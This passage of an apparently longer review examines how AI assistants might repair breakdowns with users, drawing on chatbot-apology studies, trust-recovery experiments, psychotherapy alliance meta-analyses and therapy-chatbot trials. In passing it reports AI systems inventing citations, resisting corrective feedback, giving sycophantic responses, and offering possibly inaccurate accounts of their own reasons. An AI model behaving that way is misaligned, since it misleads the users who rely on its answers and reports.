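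The evidence is weaker on what the assistant should say. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between three kinds of apology from a chatbot: a bare "I'm sorry", one that expressed sympathy, and one that explained the mistake. Participants generally preferred the explanation, but they preferred sympathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. They were reading about a fictional user's conversation, and the chatbot always corrected its mistake. The experiment shows which wording people like after a successful repair, but it did not test whether the wording restores trust.

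In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people watched a language model answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. Their trust dropped immediately and then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later, though some participants remained distrustful even after the later correct answers. The experiment found no difference between showing people confidence scores, explaining what the system could do, and letting them give it feedback. With about 23 people per group, it could have missed a moderate difference. Everyone received one of the three measures, so the experiment can't show how trust would have recovered without any.

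Most of the other controlled tests involve robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites experiments in which an explanation worked better with an apology, and a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation of the failure did. People also trusted a robot more if it tried to fix the problem, even imperfectly, than if it did nothing. However, *When Robots Say No* cites a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results. The paper also reports that these strategies did not restore trust to its original level.

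The strategies also overlap, which makes them hard to compare. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one of the long explanations blames a smudged camera, says a staff member has cleaned the lens, and promises that "this won't happen again". If people trust the robot more after hearing this, they could be responding to the stated cause, the repair or the promise.

Promising not to repeat a mistake is risky. According to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repair attempts, and apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. An assistant without memory of earlier sessions can't keep a promise never to remove the filters again, but it can add a test that fails whenever they are missing and tell the owner about it.

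An explanation also has to be accurate, and a language model's account of its own reasons may not be. Describing the mismatch, as in "I built scrolling and you wanted numbered pages", is safer because the user can confirm it from the conversation.

Some users care little about any of these words. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology only partly restored trust, and it improved people's view of the robot's communication more than their view of its competence. The more pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct its mistake. The shop owner may well be similarly pessimistic after two wrong versions. A sentence admitting the mistake and a link to a working page 7 would probably help more than a longer apology.

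### Checking that a correction held

Even good feedback doesn't guarantee a fix. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment on real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases when it tried to improve its reply without seeing the complaint, and in 89% when it could read it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%, so it still failed almost half of the time with the complaint available. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models feedback from a source with nearly complete access to the right answers, and some errors remained after several attempts. For the strongest model it tested, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, most of these errors were due to the model resisting the feedback, not to poor feedback.

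#### Restating the correction

The assistant can first restate the correction in different words and say where it will apply, for example, "I'll show 50 orders per page, here and on the customer list." The user can then object before the assistant changes a list they wanted to leave alone.

The assistant should also write the correction down somewhere it will read later, and the wording may matter. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied very small models that call software tools. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, the probability that a model would choose the same call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this increase occurred because the model could copy the text of the failed call. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed about three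 quarters of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt and trying again was worse still, because the model was back in the situation that had led to the mistake. The largest model in the study had only 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. But it is easy to record "order lists use numbered pages" instead of "don't use infinite scroll", or to start a fresh chat with the correction.

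#### Applying it to earlier work

A correction often affects more than the part the user complained about. If the user asked for pagination on the order list and the agent built infinite scrolling, it may have done the same on the customer list, or written an export that saves only the orders loaded so far. The agent should fix whatever clearly follows from the correction and ask about the rest.

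Then the assistant should test the result by opening page 7, counting the orders on it and trying the filters. A second model's judgment is a poor substitute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a strong model to compare two revised replies, only one of which had fixed a known error. It chose the fixed reply 54.6% of the time for revisions by Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% of the time for revisions by the smaller model. On real conversations the figures were lower, at 34% and 54%, but there a human annotator often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on which replies had fixed the problem.

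#### Looking for the same error later

An agent can apply a correction to one task and repeat the error on the next, as GPT-4.1 may have done when it again placed the cream puzzle piece without rotating it. The agent should therefore check for the old error in similar work. If the owner repeats a complaint, even in different words, the agent should treat that as a sign that the first repair failed.

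How long to keep looking depends on how often the error used to occur. If the agent lost the filters in half of its edits, there is a 1 in 8 chance that three edits in a row will go well by luck. After five good edits, the chance is about 3%. If it lost them in only one edit out of ten, it would take 33 good edits in a row for the chance to fall that low. Few users will watch for that long, so an automatic test that runs after every edit catches rare errors better.

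## Whether repair improves outcomes

An automatic test can show that the filters still work, but not whether repairing the collaboration left the shop owner better off than a quick fix without discussion would have. Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar question for decades, and most of their evidence is indirect. They have most often studied whether patients with a stronger alliance recover better. Less often, they have studied whether patients do worse after ruptures, and better if the therapist repairs them. In the studies closest to an experiment, researchers train some therapists in repair and compare their patients with those of other therapists.

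Several meta-analyses cover this evidence. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pools the results of studies of the alliance, and Babl and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of ruptures in July 2026. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, a 2011 article by Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, covers repair and training, as does their updated book chapter of the same title (2019).

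| What the researchers related to patients' outcomes | Studies | People | Correlation (*r*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the alliance (2018) | 295 | Over 30,000 patients | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Ruptures (2026) | 4 | 301 patients | −0.21 | −0.29 to −0.13 |
| Episodes of rupture and repair (2011) | 3 | 148 patients | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Repaired rather than unrepaired ruptures (2019) | 11 | 1,314 patients | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
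| Training therapists in repair (2011) | 7 | 343 patients | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Training therapists in repair (2019) | 6 | 276 trainees | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 one measure doesn't help predict the other. Its square is the share of variation that the two measures have in common. The correlation of 0.29 between repair and outcome therefore means that about 8% of the variation in patients' results is related to whether a rupture was repaired. Even a small correlation can matter, though. If alliance and outcome both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 means that about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the other patients.

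### What the correlations are based on

The link between alliance and outcome is modest but dependable. Only 2% of the 295 results were negative, and the link changes little whether the patient, the therapist or an observer rates the alliance. It is just as strong in therapy by internet, video or phone as in person. But the studies used 39 questionnaires, and even the best-established ones share less than half of their variation.

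There is much less evidence on ruptures. Babl and colleagues found 27 suitable studies, but only four reported how ruptures related to outcome. Of the 18 results in those four, 12 came from a single study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, patients with more ruptures in the third session improved less in their social lives, while those with more ruptures in the fifteenth session improved more.

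The paper reports its interval on a transformed scale, as −0.303 to −0.133, which converts to the figures in the table. This interval is probably too narrow, because the margin of error would be about a third wider even if 301 patients had each contributed one independent result. Ruptures are probably associated with poorer outcomes, but the strength of the association is uncertain.

The 2011 figure for repair is based on three studies, which found correlations between repair and outcome of 0.19, 0.26 and 0.39. Only the smallest study, with 25 patients, found a clear link on its own. All three inferred ruptures from drops in patients' ratings of the alliance. One counted a repair when the rating returned to within a quarter of a point of its old level in three to five sessions.

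*Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (Drug and Alcohol Findings, 2018) raises the "intriguing possibility" that a repaired rupture helps patients more than no rupture at all. It drew on the larger analysis of repair, which the same researchers had first published as an article in 2018. Comparing repaired with unrepaired ruptures can't settle this, because both groups had ruptures. If anything, Babl and colleagues' result suggests that patients do better with fewer ruptures. An assistant therefore has no reason to provoke friction to repair it, even though much of the friction in the Claude.ai logs ended productively.

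### Whether repair causes the improvement

Patients who repair a rupture may differ from those who don't in ways that also help them recover. Suppose 100 patients have mild problems and 100 have severe ones, and that repair has no effect. In the mild group 80 patients repair a rupture, and in the severe group 20 do. Whether or not they repair one, 80% of the mild group and 20% of the severe group recover.

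Across both groups, 68 of the 100 patients who repair a rupture recover, compared with 32 of the 100 who don't repair one. That is a correlation of 0.36, larger than the one in the 2019 analysis, even though repair has no effect on recovery.

Real patients show a similar pattern. Schenk and colleagues describe a study in which patients with more severe personality problems before treatment had fewer episodes of rupture and repair, and they note that few studies account for such differences. They also report that the link between repair and outcome was 0.13 when researchers measured repair in early sessions, but 0.38 when they measured it over the whole course. They find this encouraging because late sessions may better reflect what the therapy has changed. But patients who stay to the end have more chances to repair a rupture, and they may stay because the therapy is working.

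#### Patients who get on with anyone

The same objection applies to the alliance as a whole. Zilcha-Mano and Muran distinguish a patient's general ability to form good relationships from changes in the alliance during treatment. A patient who forms good relationships easily might get on with, and recover with, any therapist.

One reply is that the therapist matters too. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which differences in alliance between therapists influenced outcomes more than differences between patients of the same therapist. If only the patient's disposition mattered, therapists who form better alliances should not get better outcomes.

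However, the findings on therapists conflict. In a study of young people, *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances were no more likely to have clients with good outcomes. Clients were more likely to have a good outcome if they rated their alliance more highly than the same therapist's other clients rated theirs. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) also describes earlier results on this question as "somewhat mixed".

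#### Patients who are already improving

A strong alliance between patient and therapist may be a result of early improvement rather than its cause, since a patient who feels better after two sessions has good reason to think well of the therapist. In a 2018 analysis, Flückiger and colleagues tested this using 66 studies that reported the correlation between alliance and outcome both with and without adjustment for factors such as patients' condition at intake and early improvement. Adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Factors the studies did not measure could still contribute to the correlation.

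A better test follows the same patients from session to session. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) did this in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, using 17 datasets covering 5,350 patients in their first seven sessions. They compared each patient's ratings with that patient's own average, so the fact that some patients get on with everybody can't explain the results.

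The alliance and patients' symptoms appeared to influence each other. When patients rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower than usual. When their symptoms at the start of a session were one standard deviation worse than usual, they rated the alliance 0.148 lower afterwards.

The second effect looks more than twice as large, but the two cover different periods. The study used symptoms to predict an alliance rating about 50 minutes later, and used the alliance to predict symptoms a week later. Patients also gave both ratings, so a good week at work could improve both. The study therefore supports a small effect of the alliance on recovery and confirms that part of the usual correlation comes from patients who are already getting better.

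The alliance may help mainly by getting patients to carry out the tasks of therapy. Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder often includes exposure tasks, in which patients face what they fear. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reviews three studies in which the alliance helped only to the extent that patients did these tasks. The studies with the most frequent measurements of alliance and symptoms found no effect of the alliance on symptoms.

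### Training therapists to repair ruptures

Researchers can't ethically assign patients to a bad alliance, but they can randomly choose which therapists learn to repair ruptures. The 2011 analysis found a small benefit from such training, with a correlation of 0.15. The correlation fell to 0.11 when one unusually favourable study was excluded. That study compared 11 patients in a therapy that included repair with 10 on a waiting list. The 2019 chapter also found a correlation of 0.11, but the difference between trained and untrained therapists could have been due to chance.

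That result leaves open whether training helps, because the interval runs from a slight harm to an effect about as large as the correlation between repair and outcome. Training worked better in brief treatments, in cognitive behavioural therapy, and when fewer patients had personality disorders. These comparisons divide only six studies, so the differences are better treated as ideas to test in later trials.

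The training studies also test repair less directly than they appear to, because the trained therapists may not be any better at repair. In one large project, they got worse at some skills. Other training does seem to change behaviour. Schenk and colleagues describe a study that introduced repair training partway through a 30-session treatment. Therapists then blamed and directed their patients less, and patients expressed themselves more openly. More expressive patients had better outcomes, but this is again only a correlation.

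One study, described by Safran and colleagues, came closer to testing repair on the patients who needed it. Researchers identified patients whose therapy seemed to be failing and offered them a change. They randomly assigned those who accepted to either a therapy focused on repairing ruptures or another standard treatment. Patients in the first group were more likely to stay in therapy. Staying doesn't mean they recovered, but it gave them a chance to benefit from the rest of the treatment.

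### Trials of therapy chatbots

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a language model, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, 106 of them used Therabot for four weeks and 104 went on a waiting list.

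Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale where a fall of 5 is clinically meaningful. Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that they felt able to trust and communicate with the chatbot to a similar degree.

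The trial shows that Therabot users improved more than people on a waiting list, and that people can report an alliance with a chatbot. It doesn't show that the alliance caused the improvement, because the waiting-list group had no chatbot to form an alliance with. It also doesn't test whether a chatbot can repair a rupture. Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted participants to correct 13 inappropriate ones, so staff did some of the repair.

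Surveys provide little evidence about causes. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people who reported a stronger alliance with a chatbot also used it more often (correlation 0.26). The alliance may have led them to use it more, or frequent use may have strengthened the alliance. In either case, frequent use isn't evidence of recovery. About 11% of respondents reported bad experiences, including feeling misunderstood and receiving sycophantic responses.

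The missing experiment would be much easier to run with chatbots than with therapists, because a developer can switch off rupture repair for half of the users and leave everything else the same, which a therapist can't do for half of their patients. Other trials have already compared different chatbots. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week, double-blind trial in which 160 people used one of two versions of the chatbot Woebot, one with generative AI and one based on fixed rules. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone.

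Neither trial isolated the effect of repair, and no published trial appears to have randomly assigned users to either an assistant that repairs ruptures or an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues asked experts to judge replies to written scenarios, and Chai and colleagues tested repair on simulated clients instructed to open up once the counsellor addressed the strain.

The field experiment with an insurance company's chatbot randomised real customers, but the breakdowns were mostly messages that the chatbot couldn't match to a request. Other experiments have measured trust or preference instead of results. For example, *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of which of eight repair strategies users preferred, but users may prefer a strategy, such as an apology, that leaves them with the wrong result.

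### Judging the work apart from the relationship

In therapy, patients often report both the alliance and their own symptoms, so their mood can affect both answers. With a coding agent, researchers can measure trust and results separately. The owner can say whether they trust the agent, while the bookkeeper tests the list by looking for five old orders. If the bookkeeper finds all five, the list works, even if the owner is annoyed.

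Repair may well affect the user's satisfaction and the quality of the work differently. In the experiment on clarifying questions, people who had answered an assistant's questions were more satisfied but also accepted more faulty answers. Repair could have the same side effect if an owner who feels understood stops checking the filters. An agent can also deliver a perfect list to an owner who never wants to use the agent again.

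The bond probably matters less to the product than it does in therapy, because an owner who dislikes the agent can still get working code from it. Agreement on the goal and the method should matter more directly, since a correction like "I meant numbered pages" changes what the agent builds. The bond may still affect the code by changing what the owner does, much as the alliance seems to help some patients by getting them to do their exposure tasks. A discouraged owner may stop answering questions, skip the test of page 7 or close the window.

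The product can also be hard to judge. *Repair as Representational Work* points out that generative systems return much larger results than earlier chatbots did, which users find harder to inspect. An automatic test can confirm that page 7 shows 50 orders, but it won't show that the bookkeeper searches by customer name. A good measure of success therefore has to include whether the product serves its purpose.

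Puzzles avoid this difficulty because the right solution is known. *PARLEY* (2026) compared how often pairs of AI agents solved puzzles with and without instructions for repairing six kinds of collaboration failure. This measures task success separately from the relationship between collaborators, but without human users it can't show whether repair keeps a frustrated person from leaving.

#### An experiment that could settle it

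As soon as a detector finds a likely breakdown, a developer could randomly assign the user to one of three versions of the agent. The first would correct the work and carry on, the second would make the same correction and also acknowledge the mistake, and the third would ask what was wrong before changing anything. If the second version did better than the first, the acknowledgement itself would have helped. If only the third did better, the benefit would probably come from the information in the user's answer.

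The comparison has to include everyone in each group, even those who leave immediately. Counting only the users whose repair succeeded would repeat the problem in the therapy studies, where easy cases make repair look effective.

The number of users the experiment needs depends on how much repair helps. If the effect were as large as the 2019 estimate for training therapists, comparing two versions would take about 650 users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it were as large as the link between repair and outcome, about 80 would be enough. Both numbers are small for a widely used assistant, but detecting a rare harm, such as lost data, would take many more users.

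Finally, the researchers would have to count the time repair takes. If the owner spends ten extra minutes on a repair and gets the same order list, the repair has made that session worse. It could still be worthwhile if the owner then gives the agent the customer list and stops checking every line, but only if the agent handles that list well enough to justify the trust.
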